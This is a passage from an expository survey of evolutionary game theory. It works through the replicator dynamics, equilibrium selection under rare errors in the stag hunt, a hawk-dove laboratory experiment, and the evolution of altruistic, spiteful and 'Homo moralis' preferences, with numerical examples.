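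Around 1990 many theorists turned to evolution because it required much less of the players, who need to know only which choices have done well, not why. A state that attracts all nearby states is a Nash equilibrium under any learning rule that increases the share of better strategies relative to worse ones, as it is under the replicator equation. Three textbooks made the approach standard: Jörgen Weibull's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995), Larry Samuelson's *Evolutionary Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1997) and William Sandholm's *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2010).

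### Imitation and best response

The replicator equation can describe people who copy one another. In this model, each person occasionally compares payoffs with someone chosen at random and considers switching strategies only if the other person earns more. The probability of switching is then proportional to the difference in their payoffs.

Let x_i be the share of people who use strategy i and f_i their average payoff. Encounters between users of i and users of j happen in proportion to x_i x_j, and the net gain to i from these encounters is k x_i x_j (f_i − f_j). This is negative when j does better. Adding up over all the strategies j gives

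dx_i/dt = k x_i (f_i − f̄),

which is the replicator equation multiplied by k.

In the earlier hawk-dove example, 20 per cent of the population were hawks, and they earned 0.6 more than doves. If k is a tenth, a dove that compares itself with a hawk switches 6 per cent of the time. After everyone has made one comparison, the share of hawks is just under 21 per cent, much as it was with births. The result is the same if people see only how a single contest turned out, because luck averages out.

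Mailath cites a derivation of this kind by Karl Schlag and another by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin. In the second, a single person learns only from experience, becoming more likely to repeat actions that have worked well, and their behavior also follows an equation like the replicator equation.

Other models assume that people work out the best reply to what the population is doing now. If everyone reconsiders about once per unit of time, the share x of the best strategy grows at the rate 1 − x, and the share of every other strategy shrinks in proportion to its size. A hawk-dove population that starts with 10 per cent hawks then reaches an even split after 0.6 units of time.

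Best-response learners can also adopt a strategy that nobody is using. In a population of doves, imitators remain doves because they have no hawk to copy, but a best-response learner switches to hawk because escalating against a dove has a higher payoff. Imitation, however, can spread a strategy that is better than average but not the best, provided there are at least three strategies.

Imitation and best-response learning can lead to different outcomes. In rock-scissors-paper, the population shares of the three strategies follow a closed loop under imitation, but approach one third each under best-response learning. When paper is the best reply, its payoff falls as more people switch to it, because paper earns zero against itself. The best reply's advantage therefore keeps shrinking, even as the best reply changes from one strategy to another.

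### Rare errors

In the stag hunt, both rules take the population to all-stag if more than three quarters hunt stag at the start, and otherwise to all-hare. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 1990 that the population does not stay there permanently, because small shocks never stop and enough of them will eventually coincide to push it to the other equilibrium. If shocks are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the state that is hardest to leave, which Foster and Young called stochastically stable.

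Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, applied the idea to a finite population in which individuals make mistakes or experiment. Suppose each of ten hunters chooses the best reply to what the whole group, including himself, did last time, but does the opposite with a small probability. The group leaves all-hare only if at least eight hunters err at once, because seven stag hunters are too few to make stag worthwhile. For the same reason, three errors are enough to move the group away from all-stag.

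If each hunter errs 10 per cent of the time, a group hunting stag switches to hare after about 14 periods on average, while a group hunting hare takes 2.7 million periods to switch to stag. The group therefore hunts stag in only about five periods in a million. This share shrinks further as errors become rarer, so rare errors select hare even though everyone would be better off hunting stag.

The selected equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to it. Game theorists call this equilibrium risk-dominant because its action is also the best choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either action. A hunter with that belief expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Young obtained the same result in 1993 for people who choose the best reply to a sample of past games. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium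 Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) extends the calculation to players who care about risk itself, which moves the threshold between the two basins. A hunter who dislikes risk would need more than a three-in-four chance that the other player will hunt stag before doing the same.

Mailath uses the theory to explain why large groups find it harder to cooperate. Suppose a successful stag hunt needs all n members of a party and is worth V to each. Hunting stag is risk-dominant only if V is more than 3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 6 for a pair, 12 for a party of three and 1,536 for a party of ten. The threshold rises because a larger party has more people who might not turn up, not because anyone has a greater temptation to defect.

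### How long is the long run?

If 50 people hunt instead of 10, it takes 13 simultaneous errors to move the group out of the stag equilibrium. The table shows the average number of periods before the group leaves each equilibrium.

| Hunters | Error rate | Periods before leaving stag | Periods before leaving hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 14 | 2.7 million |
| 10 | 1% | 8,800 | 230 trillion |
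| 50 | 10% | 1,000 | about 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 50 | 1% | 400 trillion | about 10⁶⁵ |

A village of 50 that starts with stag and errs 1 per cent of the time will therefore keep hunting stag for longer than the universe has existed, even if each period lasts only a day. The prediction that it will end up with hare is correct but useless. More frequent errors shorten the wait but make the theory less accurate, because it describes what happens as errors become very rare. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) points out that the error rate must be far below one divided by the population size.

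Glenn Ellison replied in 1993 that the wait is much shorter if people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 50 hunters stand in a circle and each hunts with the person on either side. A hunter with one neighbour who hunts stag and one who hunts hares averages 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so he chooses hare. If two adjacent hunters choose hare by mistake in the same period, both stay with it, and the hunters on either side of them switch to hare in the next period. Hare hunting spreads by one person in each direction every period and reaches everyone after 24 periods.

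With an error rate of 1 per cent, two adjacent hunters err together about once in 200 periods, so the village leaves stag within a few hundred periods instead of 400 trillion. Two adjacent stag hunters in a circle of hare hunters, by contrast, would both switch back to hare. Local interaction therefore answers the objection about time, but here it speeds up the move to the worse outcome.

### Ways to reach the better equilibrium

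The prediction that hare will be selected also depends on how people learn. In a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, people meet in random pairs and copy whichever strategy actually earned more. Suppose two of 50 hare hunters try stag by mistake and happen to meet. They earn 4 each while everyone else earns 3, so the others copy them. Two errors can therefore be enough to move the population from hare to stag, whereas the reverse takes at least 11, so rare errors select stag in this model. Miękisz's *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* compares the model with that of Kandori and colleagues.

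Group size also matters. In a group of four, a single hare hunter earns 3, while the three stag hunters average 2.67 because the one paired with him gets nothing. One error is then enough to move the group away from stag, and hare prevails again. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes a different effect in a related model, where a growing population shifts from the efficient equilibrium to the risk-dominant one. Lucky meetings presumably matter less when there are many pairs and the error rate is fixed.

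Communication can also help, even though messages don't directly affect payoffs. Suppose everyone hunts hares, and a few mutants begin to give a new signal. They hunt stag with anyone who returns it and hares with everyone else. They earn 4 with one another and 3 otherwise, so they spread. A cheat who gives the signal and then hunts hares gets only 3, so the signal is harder to exploit than a green beard. Mailath concludes from several models of this kind that evolution can destabilise inefficient outcomes if newcomers can recognise one another.

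James Bergin and Bart Lipman raised a more general objection in 1996. They proved that if error rates can vary between states, errors can select any equilibrium in which a lone deviator is strictly worse off. In the group of ten, suppose hunters err 1 per cent of the time when everyone hunts hares, but once in a million times when everyone hunts stag, perhaps because contented people experiment less. The group then hunts stag about 97 per cent of the time.

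The theory is still useful for prediction, because some patterns of error are more plausible than others. Lawrence Blume showed that the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected if the chance of an error depends only on how much payoff the player loses by making it. In the stag hunt, the first hunter to switch from stag to hare loses 1, while the first to switch from hare to stag loses 3. If larger losses make errors rarer, hare becomes even more stable. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the link between stochastic stability and risk dominance holds under fairly broad assumptions. Using the theory to predict behaviour still requires evidence about how people learn and what makes them experiment.

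### Hawks and doves in the laboratory

Researchers can use the hawk-dove game to test the theory without waiting for rare errors. The theory predicts a mixture of hawks and doves if everyone belongs to one population, but if there are two populations and each person plays only members of the other, it predicts that one will become all hawks and the other all doves.

The mixture is unstable, as it is with owners and intruders, because a slight excess of hawks in one group favours doves in the other, and the difference between the groups grows. Group membership then settles contests much as ownership does under the Bourgeois strategy, even if the players do not know there are two groups.

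Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Earlier experiments had given people a limited number of rounds, and in one of them only 14 per cent of two-population games came within one player of the predicted split. Oprea and colleagues instead let students change their choice at any moment and as often as they liked. The payoffs to the player on the left were:

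| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes, and a computer assigned everyone's first choice in each period at random. Students saw only two neutral labels, the payoffs, and their opponents' average choice and earnings. In half of the periods, each student played against everyone else. In the other half, the session split into two groups that played only among themselves. Nobody told the students which arrangement they were in or when it changed.

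With one population, the share of hawks reached the predicted two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, the overall share rose at first and then moved about halfway towards the predicted one half. By the end of a period, the shares of hawks in the two groups differed by 60 percentage points on average, compared with 23 when the same students played as one population. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 21 points in a single population of this size.

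The separation made the students richer on average but less equal. In one population they earned 55 per cent of the maximum total, almost exactly the five ninths the theory predicts. In two populations they were earning 77 per cent by the end of a period. Complete separation would have given them the maximum, but each hawk would have earned 15 and each dove 3.

The students in the dovish group had good reason to resist playing dove, and on average one or two of them were still playing hawk at the end. Oprea and colleagues also noticed a burst of hawkish play early in the two-population periods, especially the later ones. They thought it might reflect vendettas between the groups, and it faded within the two minutes.

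The experiment is strong evidence that the structure of a population affects which equilibrium people reach, but it is less informative about how they learn. Under the replicator equation, the group that starts with more hawks should end up as the hawks. The starting shares had a clear effect only when one group began above two thirds hawks and the other below, and in that case any rule that moves people towards better payoffs makes the same prediction. Even then, the previous period mattered. When the random start favoured the group that had previously been the hawks, that group became the hawks again about 90 per cent of the time, but when it favoured the other group, each outcome was about equally likely.

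Many real populations are neither completely mixed nor completely separate. Benndorf, Martinez Martinez and Normann therefore gave encounters between two groups a weight of κ and encounters within each group a weight of 1 − κ. With the payoffs in the table, the replicator equation predicts the same mixture of hawks and doves in both groups if κ is below one half, and one group of all hawks and one of all doves if κ is above two thirds. For values in between, it predicts that one group will be all hawks while the other remains mixed, which neither of the simpler arrangements can produce. Their continuous-time experiment largely confirmed these predictions.

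### Dominated strategies

A strategy is strictly dominated if another one earns more whatever the opponents do. If better strategies always grow faster than worse ones, a strictly dominated strategy disappears, as cooperation does in the donation game with random matching. But Josef Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in 2011 that strictly dominated strategies can survive under many reasonable learning rules that let people try strategies nobody is using. If the population keeps cycling, a strategy can always be slightly worse than another and still be better than average often enough to keep attracting people.

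Weakly dominated strategies, which are sometimes worse and never better than some alternative, can survive even under the replicator equation. The ultimatum game is the best-known example. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder should accept any positive amount, but in experiments people reject offers of as much as 30 per cent.

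Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer can offer either $5, which the responder always accepts, or $2. Rejecting $2 is weakly dominated, because it costs the responder $2 after a low offer and makes no difference otherwise. If more than three eighths of responders would reject a low offer, proposers earn more on average by offering $5. Low offers then become rare, so the responders who would reject them lose almost nothing and have little reason to change. John Gale, Ken Binmore and Samuelson argued in 1995 that fair offers can persist in this way because proposers have more to lose from a mistake and so learn faster than responders.

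Fair offers can still disappear. When nobody makes a low offer, the share of responders who would reject one can drift, and if it falls below three eighths, low offers spread. Binmore and Samuelson found that a largely fair outcome can nonetheless be stable if a few people switch strategies for reasons unrelated to payoff. Even a very small flow of new rejecters can be enough, because selection against rejecting is very weak when low offers are rare.

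## The evolution of preferences that others can see

In the ultimatum game, a responder who hates unfair treatment can do better than a selfish one if proposers know which type they face. A selfish proposer will offer $2 to a selfish responder but $5 to one who would reject $2. Models of preference evolution treat this dislike of unfairness as an inherited taste and are used to study whether people who have it leave more descendants.

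The economist Robert Frank gave the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). A blush may expose a lie, but someone known to blush is easier to trust. Frank used a model to explain tastes by their ability to commit people to actions that will later seem unattractive. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this kind of argument into a general method and showed that a taste for reciprocity can be evolutionarily stable in a simple game between players who know each other's preferences.

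In these models, people inherit preferences, meet in pairs and play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences. They then reproduce according to their material payoffs, regardless of how satisfied they are with the outcome. Someone who enjoys a partner's success will act on that feeling, but the enjoyment itself has no direct effect on how many children they have. The usual reason for assuming equilibrium is that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences do. Evolutionary stability means the same for preferences as for strategies.

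### Spite at the lake

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, uses the example of two people who fish in the same lake. If one fishes with effort x and the other with effort y, the first earns

(10 − y/2)x − x².

The more one partner fishes, the less the other gains from each unit of effort, because fewer fish are left. If the partner's effort is y, a person who cares only about their own payoff does best to choose an effort of 5 − y/4. Two such people therefore each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16.

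Suppose a mutant appears who wants to maximise their own payoff minus half of their partner's. The mutant has an extra reason to fish more, because doing so hurts the partner, so the mutant's best effort is 5 − y/8. When the mutant meets a payoff maximiser, the mutant fishes 4.52 and the partner 3.87. The mutant earns about 16.02 and the partner 14.98. Nearly everyone else is in a pair of payoff maximisers and earns 16, so the mutation spreads.

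If the partner had continued to fish 4, overfishing would have lowered the mutant's payoff by 0.27. But the partner fishes less, which adds 0.29 to the mutant's payoff. A payoff maximiser could not get the same result by threatening to fish 4.52. If the partner believed the threat and cut back to 3.87, the threatener would do best to fish only 4.03, so the partner has no reason to believe it. The spiteful mutant actually wants to fish 4.52, and a partner who can see this fishes less. Visible spite therefore works as a commitment, an idea that economists trace to Thomas Schelling's work on strategy in 1960.

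When two spiteful people meet, each fishes 4.44 and earns only 14.81. Spite therefore stops spreading once about 13 per cent of the population is spiteful, if the only possible preferences are payoff maximisation and spite of this strength.

Companies can commit themselves in a similar way through their managers' contracts. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) describes a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in which two firms sell the same product. Suppose the price is 16 minus the total quantity and each unit costs 4 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units and earns a profit of 16. If one owner instead gives profit a weight of 0.4 and sales revenue 0.6 in the manager's bonus, that firm produces 5.6 units, its rival cuts back to 3.2, and the first firm's profit rises to 17.92.

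These weights are also the equilibrium when both owners choose contracts, but each firm then makes only 11.52. The model weakens Milton Friedman's argument from market selection. Like the fishing example, it requires the rival to know what the manager wants.

### From spite to altruism

To find out how much spite is stable, suppose that each person's payoff is (m + ky)x − x², where k is between −1 and 1, and that people maximise their own payoff plus α times their partner's. A positive α means altruism and a negative one means spite. Economists use "altruism" here for a preference, even if acting on it raises the actor's own fitness.

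A person with weight α responds to a partner's effort y with

x = [m + k(1 + α)y]/2.

One more unit of effort by a mutant therefore changes the partner's effort by k(1 + α)/2. Each unit of that change is worth k times the mutant's effort to the mutant. A resident, meanwhile, counts α times the effect of extra effort on the partner, and that effect is k times the partner's effort. When everyone makes the same effort, the two considerations are equal if α = k(1 + α)/2. Residents who follow their own preferences then already choose the effort that would be best for a mutant. Solving for α gives

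α = k/(2 − k).

The stable weight α equals the change in the partner's effort when one's own effort rises by one unit. In the fishing example, k is −1/2 and the stable α is −0.2. Against a resident with this preference, a mutant with effort y earns 7.5y − 0.9y², which is highest at 4.17, the same effort that residents choose. The table shows outcomes for populations where everyone has the same α.

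| α | Effort of each | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 16.67 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| −0.2 | 4.17 | 15.63 |
| −0.5 | 4.44 | 14.81 |

Selection thus makes everyone poorer in this example, but it makes everyone richer if efforts reinforce each other, as in teamwork. With m = 10 and k = 1/2, payoff maximisers each contribute 6.67 and earn 44.4, while people with the stable preference, α = 1/3, each contribute 7.5 and earn 46.9.

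A rare altruist with α = 1/3 among payoff maximisers earns 44.6. Its partner earns more, 46.5, but payoff maximisers earn only 44.4 with one another, so altruism spreads. This altruist influences its partner by working harder, which makes it worthwhile for the partner to work harder too, whereas Becker's altruist influenced others with gifts.

Helmut Bester and Güth published the first version of this model in 1998. They did not allow α to be negative, so they concluded that payoff maximisation was stable whenever one person's effort lowers the return on the other's. Two years later, Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov pointed out that spite evolves in this case if α can be negative. In 2012, Alger and Jörgen Weibull extended the result to other games with smoothly varying payoffs and a single equilibrium for each pair of preferences. Stable preferences are spiteful if one person's effort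 lowers the return on the other's, altruistic if it raises that return, and selfish if it does neither.

Alger and Weibull suggest that people who lived by hunting big game together may have evolved more altruism than people who gathered scarce food separately. This is speculation, and one difficulty is that the same people usually do many things together. Someone who competes with a neighbour when fishing but hunts with the same neighbour would need a weight of −0.2 for fishing and 1/3 for hunting, or some compromise between them.

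### Which departures from self-interest?

Altruism and spite are only two of the ways people might fail to maximise their payoffs. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, proved a much more general result, which covers almost every game with smooth payoffs and continuously variable choices, and almost every kind of distortion in what people want. As long as others can see the distortion, some degree of it, positive or negative, gives a player a higher payoff against a payoff maximiser than having no distortion would. A population in which higher earners become more common will therefore not settle on pure payoff maximisation.

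The proof works because a small departure from the best choice barely lowers a player's payoff. At the lake, fishing 4.1 instead of 4 directly lowers the payoff by 0.01, but the partner's response raises it by 0.05. The direct loss grows with the square of the departure, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to it, so the gain is larger for small departures in the right direction.

The theorem excludes one outcome but does not identify which preferences will take over. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate it with a game that has the same payoffs as the fishing example, but in which people misjudge the return on their own effort. According to their formula, people with the stable belief act as if the 10 in the payoff were 10.53. People with this overconfidence fish 4.21 each and earn 15.51. Overconfidence is also stable when efforts reinforce each other, whereas spite is not. In the fishing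 example, either spite or overconfidence can therefore evolve, depending on which trait the theorist allows to vary.

Visible commitment can also be an advantage in games with a few separate actions, such as hawk-dove, which the theorem does not cover. Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull studied populations in which some people always want to play hawk, others always want to play dove, and the rest maximise their payoff. With V = 2 and C = 4, two payoff maximisers each escalate half the time and earn 0.5. A payoff maximiser who meets a committed hawk backs down, and the hawk gets 2. Committed hawks spread until they make up 60 per cent of the population. Everyone then earns 0.2 on average, because both sides escalate in 40 per cent of contests, up from a quarter before.

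These harmful outcomes may depend on how few preferences the models allow. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes mutants that behave like residents when they meet residents but cooperate with one another. At the lake, such mutants would earn the same 15.63 as spiteful residents when they meet them, and could earn 16.67 with each other by fishing 3.33. They would therefore spread, much like the stag hunters who recognise one another by a new signal.

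In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a necessary condition for stability in games with a finite number of actions. If players can see each other's preferences and any preference can arise, an outcome can be stable only if no other strategy would earn more when both players use it. In the stag hunt, this rules out both players hunting hare.

The mutants need more complicated preferences than the residents, since they must identify their partner's type and treat each type differently. If this takes effort to learn or requires a larger brain, the burden could outweigh the gain and keep the mutants from displacing simple spite or altruism. Claims about which preferences evolve therefore depend on which ones can arise and how great a burden they impose, and Alger suggests that research on the brain might help to narrow the range.

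### Hidden preferences

If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a rare spiteful mutant cannot make a partner fish less. The partner expects to meet an ordinary payoff maximiser and fishes 4. The mutant then fishes 4.5 and earns 15.75, less than the 16 a payoff maximiser would earn, so spite disappears. Altruism in the teamwork example also fails, because a partner who cannot see it does not work harder in response.

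Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied the case in which preferences are hidden. If matching is also random and the population is large, payoff maximisation is stable again. A rare mutant almost always meets residents who behave as usual, and payoff maximisers already choose the best reply to that behaviour, so a mutant with different preferences can at most do equally well. For example, a person who simply likes to fish exactly 4 earns as much as a payoff maximiser, and selection favours neither as long as the game stays the same.

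When players cannot see each other's preferences, behaviour in a stable population must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. In the donation game, everyone defects. In the stag hunt, a population that all hunts stag and one that all hunts hare can both be stable. The hare population can persist because mutants who would like to hunt stag together cannot recognise each other.

In a small population, a mutant can influence residents even when its preferences are hidden. If there are only ten people, one mutant is a ninth of everyone else's possible partners, and residents who know that a mutant is present may change their behaviour even if they cannot tell who it is. Random matching also matters. Alger and Weibull (2013) found in *Homo Moralis* that payoff maximisers can lose their advantage if people with the same hidden preferences tend to meet.

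### Faking and partial visibility

The main objection to models with visible preferences is that people can fake them. At the lake, a payoff maximiser who passed for spiteful would make the partner cut back to 3.87. The impostor would then fish 4.03 and earn 16.26, more than the 16.02 that a truly spiteful person earns. Impostors should therefore spread, and partners should stop responding to signs of spite. Greenbeard genes are vulnerable to impostors in the same way.

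One reply is that some signs of emotion are hard to control. Frank's example of blushing is convincing because a liar cannot easily choose not to blush. Signals can also be informative if faking them lowers the faker's payoff. In the overconfidence example, Heifetz and colleagues let people exaggerate or hide their confidence, but doing so reduced their payoff by an amount that rose with the square of the difference between the signal and the truth. The population still did not end up maximising its payoffs. This answers the objection only where pretending does lower payoffs, and the ability to deceive may itself evolve. Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin have modelled the evolution of preferences and deception together.

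Another reply is that partners may see preferences in only some encounters. The strongly spiteful mutant, with α = −0.5, loses 0.25 when its spite is hidden and gains less than 0.03 when it is visible, so it spreads only if partners see its spite more than 91 per cent of the time. A slightly spiteful mutant, with α = −0.02, needs partners to see its spite only about 4 per cent of the time. Poor visibility therefore weakens the distortions that selection favours but does not necessarily eliminate them.

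Heifetz and colleagues found the same in their example both when preferences were hidden in a fraction of encounters and when people always saw them with a limited random error. They could not prove it for games in general, because games with uncertain preferences usually have many equilibria, and different equilibria can lead to opposite results. The assumption that preferences are visible is most plausible among people who know each other well. Alger gives the example of relatives, who often have years to observe each other's behavior.

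Biologists have developed a similar theory that does not require anyone to recognise a preference. In 1999 John McNamara, Catherine Gasson and Alasdair Houston modelled animals that inherit a rule for responding to a partner's last effort. The partners respond to each other in turn until their efforts stop changing, and these final efforts determine their fitness. Peter Taylor and Troy Day studied the same kind of rule in 2004.

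Alger shows that the preferences in the fishing example amount to rules of this type. A payoff maximiser follows the rule 5 − y/4 and the spiteful mutant follows 5 − y/8. The mutant gains because it cuts back less when the other fishes more. If the payoff maximiser starts at 4, the mutant responds with 4.5, the payoff maximiser then moves to about 3.88 and the mutant to 4.52. After these two turns each, both are within 0.01 of the equilibrium, though neither knows what the other wants.

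Responding to a partner's visible effort is much less demanding than knowing their preferences, but the relationship must last long enough for early adjustments to matter little. The argument also assumes that players react only to the last move. A payoff maximiser who realised that a stubborn partner was exploiting this habit could refuse to cut back. In the biologists' models, a rule of always making the effort that is an ESS without negotiation is itself stable. In the lake example, this means fishing 4 whatever the partner does. Spite and overconfidence bring no advantage against someone who never responds.

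## Assortative matching and moral preferences

The argument that evolution favours payoff maximisers when preferences are hidden depends on people meeting at random. But relatives are more likely than strangers to share preferences, and the same may be true of neighbours or classmates who learned their values from the same people. To study such cases, economists needed a measure of relatedness that did not depend on genes.

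### The index of assortativity

Bergstrom defined an index of assortativity in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2001; journal version 2003). The index, now usually written σ, is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner does. This difference was r in the derivation of Hamilton's rule, so cooperators do better than defectors in the donation game when σb > c.

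Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, traces the index of assortativity to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1921 used a correlation to measure how often mates share a trait. An index of 0.2 has the same effect as if a fifth of people always met their own type and the rest met at random. If half the population cooperates, cooperators then meet other cooperators 60 per cent of the time, and defectors meet cooperators 40 per cent of the time.

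For full siblings who each copy one parent at random, σ is 1/2, the same as their relatedness. Cultural inheritance can make the two differ. Suppose each child copies a parent with probability 0.8 and otherwise copies a stranger. Two siblings both copy a parent 64 per cent of the time, and in half of those cases they copy the same parent, so σ is 0.32. With b = 3 and c = 1, help between siblings no longer spreads, because σb is 0.96, which is less than c. If instead every child copies a parent but chooses the mother 80 per cent of the time, σ rises to 0.68.

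Schooling can produce assortment among unrelated people. In an example based on one by Alger and Weibull, a new teacher changes the business ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all graduates later find a business partner in their own class. Each of the 40 has 39 like-minded classmates among the other 99, so the chance of going into business with one of them is 1/2 × 39/99, or about 0.2. If there are many schools and only this class has changed, other graduates have almost no chance of finding a partner with the new ethics, so σ is also about 0.2. This assortment doesn't require anyone to know anyone else's ethics. The same calculation applies to villages, professions or religions if new values start within one group and people deal mainly with their own group.

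Bergstrom and Oded Stark modelled the effect of location using farmers who live around a lake and play a prisoner's dilemma with both neighbours. Each farmer's son copies whoever earned most among his father and the two neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator between two cooperators earns 4, one at the end of a row of cooperators earns 1, and a defector next to one cooperator earns 3. The son of the farmer at the end of the row therefore copies the cooperator who earned 4, not the defector who earned 3, so cooperators can survive in rows of three or more. Ilan Eshel, Larry Samuelson and Avner Shaked studied a similar circle in which players occasionally change strategy at random. When these changes are very rare, at least 60 per cent of the population cooperates in the long run.

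### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull asked which preferences are stable if σ is positive and preferences are hidden. In their model, people from a large population meet in pairs and play a game in which both have the same available strategies and the same payoff function. The strategies form a continuous range, such as levels of effort or the probabilities in a mixed strategy, and small changes in strategy don't make payoffs jump. People may be selfish, altruistic, spiteful, averse to inequality or devoted to a single action. They don't know their partner's preferences, but they know how likely they are to meet each type, and they play a Nash equilibrium given that knowledge.

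Let w(x, y) be the payoff to someone who plays x against a partner who plays y. The stable preference is to maximise

(1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x), with κ = σ.

The first term is the person's actual payoff, and the second is the payoff they would get if their partner did the same. Alger and Weibull call someone with such preferences *Homo moralis*, and κ the degree of morality. A person with κ = 0 simply maximises their own payoff, while a person with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everybody did it, a version of Kant's principle. Bergstrom's semi-Kantian maxim for full siblings corresponds to κ = 1/2.

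They prove that *Homo moralis* with κ = σ is stable against every mutant that behaves differently, provided that *Homo moralis* has only one best reply to each strategy it plays in equilibrium. They also prove, assuming that a mutant committed to any given strategy can arise, that any other preference is unstable if it leads to a single equilibrium strategy and *Homo moralis* would not play that strategy in equilibrium.

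The reason *Homo moralis* resists invasion is that it already does what would be best for a rare mutant. Suppose residents play x and a mutant plays z. The mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is

(1 − σ)·w(z, x) + σ·w(z, z).

*Homo moralis* maximises this value when κ = σ. The residents chose x because no other strategy gives a higher value, so a mutant that behaves differently earns less than they do. Since payoffs are continuous, this remains true when mutants are a small share of the population.

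The fishing game shows both parts of the theorem. Payoff maximisers fish 4 each and earn 16. If σ is 1/2, a rare mutant that fishes 3.6 earns 15.84 with a payoff maximiser and 16.56 with another mutant. Its average is 16.2, so it spreads. In a population of *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2, everyone fishes 3.64 and earns 16.53. A payoff-maximising mutant there fishes 4.04. It earns 16.73 with a resident but only 15.92 with another mutant, for an average of 16.33, so it cannot invade.

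Selection acts only on what people do, so selfish people can survive where morality would make no difference to their behaviour. Alger and Weibull give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. *Homo moralis* always defects if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3. In between, it mixes the two, cooperating two thirds of the time when κ is 1/2. So if σ is below 1/4, payoff maximisers and *Homo moralis* both defect, and selection favours neither.

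The stable degree of altruism or spite depends on the game when preferences are visible, but when they are hidden, the stable κ depends only on who meets whom. A fine for overfishing would change how much *Homo moralis* fishes, but it would select for a different κ only if it also changed who fished together. The same person could be highly moral within the family and nearly selfish in a large market, because relatives share values more often than strangers do.

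People may also be able to see which group a partner belongs to, but not the partner's values. In the business example, the stable κ is then 39/99, or about 0.39, between classmates and zero between graduates of different classes. Alger and Weibull suggest that language, religion and nationality could have the same effect, though they acknowledge that this may be controversial.

### How morality differs from altruism

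An altruist maximises w(x, y) + α·w(y, x), where α is the weight on the partner's payoff. In many games, altruists with α = σ behave just as *Homo moralis* does with κ = σ. In the fishing game, both choose an effort of

10/[2 + (1 + σ)/2].

| σ | Effort of each | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 1/4 | 3.81 | 16.33 |
| 1/2 | 3.64 | 16.53 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 16.67 |

Altruists fish less because their fishing leaves less for their partner, while moral players fish less because they would catch less if their partner fished as hard as they do. When both players make the same effort, these two losses are equal. If relatives can see each other's preferences, they also have the same strategic reason for spite as strangers do. Alger reports that the stable α in games of this kind is then below r.

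Morality can also look like generosity when players have different roles. Suppose one of two people, chosen at random, has 90 and the other has 10, and the richer one may give some to the poorer one. If payoffs equal the logarithm of wealth, a person with κ = 1/2 gives about 23 and a person with κ = 1 gives 40, which leaves both with 50. An altruist who puts the same weight on the other person's payoff would give the same amount, but the moral player gives because a rule of giving when rich would also benefit them if they turned out to be poor.

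The two kinds of preference lead to different behaviour in the stag hunt. Suppose everyone hunts hares. A moral player who switched to stag would get 0, but would get 4 if the partner switched too, so they value stag at 4κ and hare at 3, and switch if κ is above 3/4. An altruist never switches, however large α is, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing and the partner gets 3 either way. If κ is below 3/4, moral players can also keep hunting hares, so the theorem does not guarantee the better outcome.

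Altruists can also settle on a mixed strategy that is not evolutionarily stable. If α is 1/2, hunting stag half the time is an equilibrium among altruists, but with σ = 1/2 a mutant that always hunts stag can invade, as it could among siblings. This mixture is not an equilibrium for *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2, which values always hunting stag at 3 and mixing at only 2.5.

Moral players are not always better partners than selfish ones. Alger and Weibull credit the economist Ariel Rubinstein with an example that can be pictured as two people arriving at a narrow door. If one goes first and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both push forward or both wait, neither gets anything. In a country where everyone always pushes forward, two locals who meet both get 0. A selfish visitor would wait, as would an altruist, so the visitor would get 1 and the local 2. But a visitor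 with κ = 1 would go first half the time, because that is the best rule if both people follow it, and the local would get only 1 on average. The locals would therefore rather meet the selfish visitor. If a coin toss decided who should go first, two people with κ = 1 would follow it and average 1.5 each, compared with 0.75 without it.

### Groups, migration and war

The theorem takes σ as given. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, derive it from how people live in groups and migrate between them. Human ancestors probably spent more than a million years in groups of between 5 and 150 adults, with limited migration between groups. The model has many islands with the same number of adults on each. The adults on an island play a game for material payoffs, such as food or income, which affect their survival and their number of offspring. Some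 offspring move to other islands, and all offspring compete for the places that become free.

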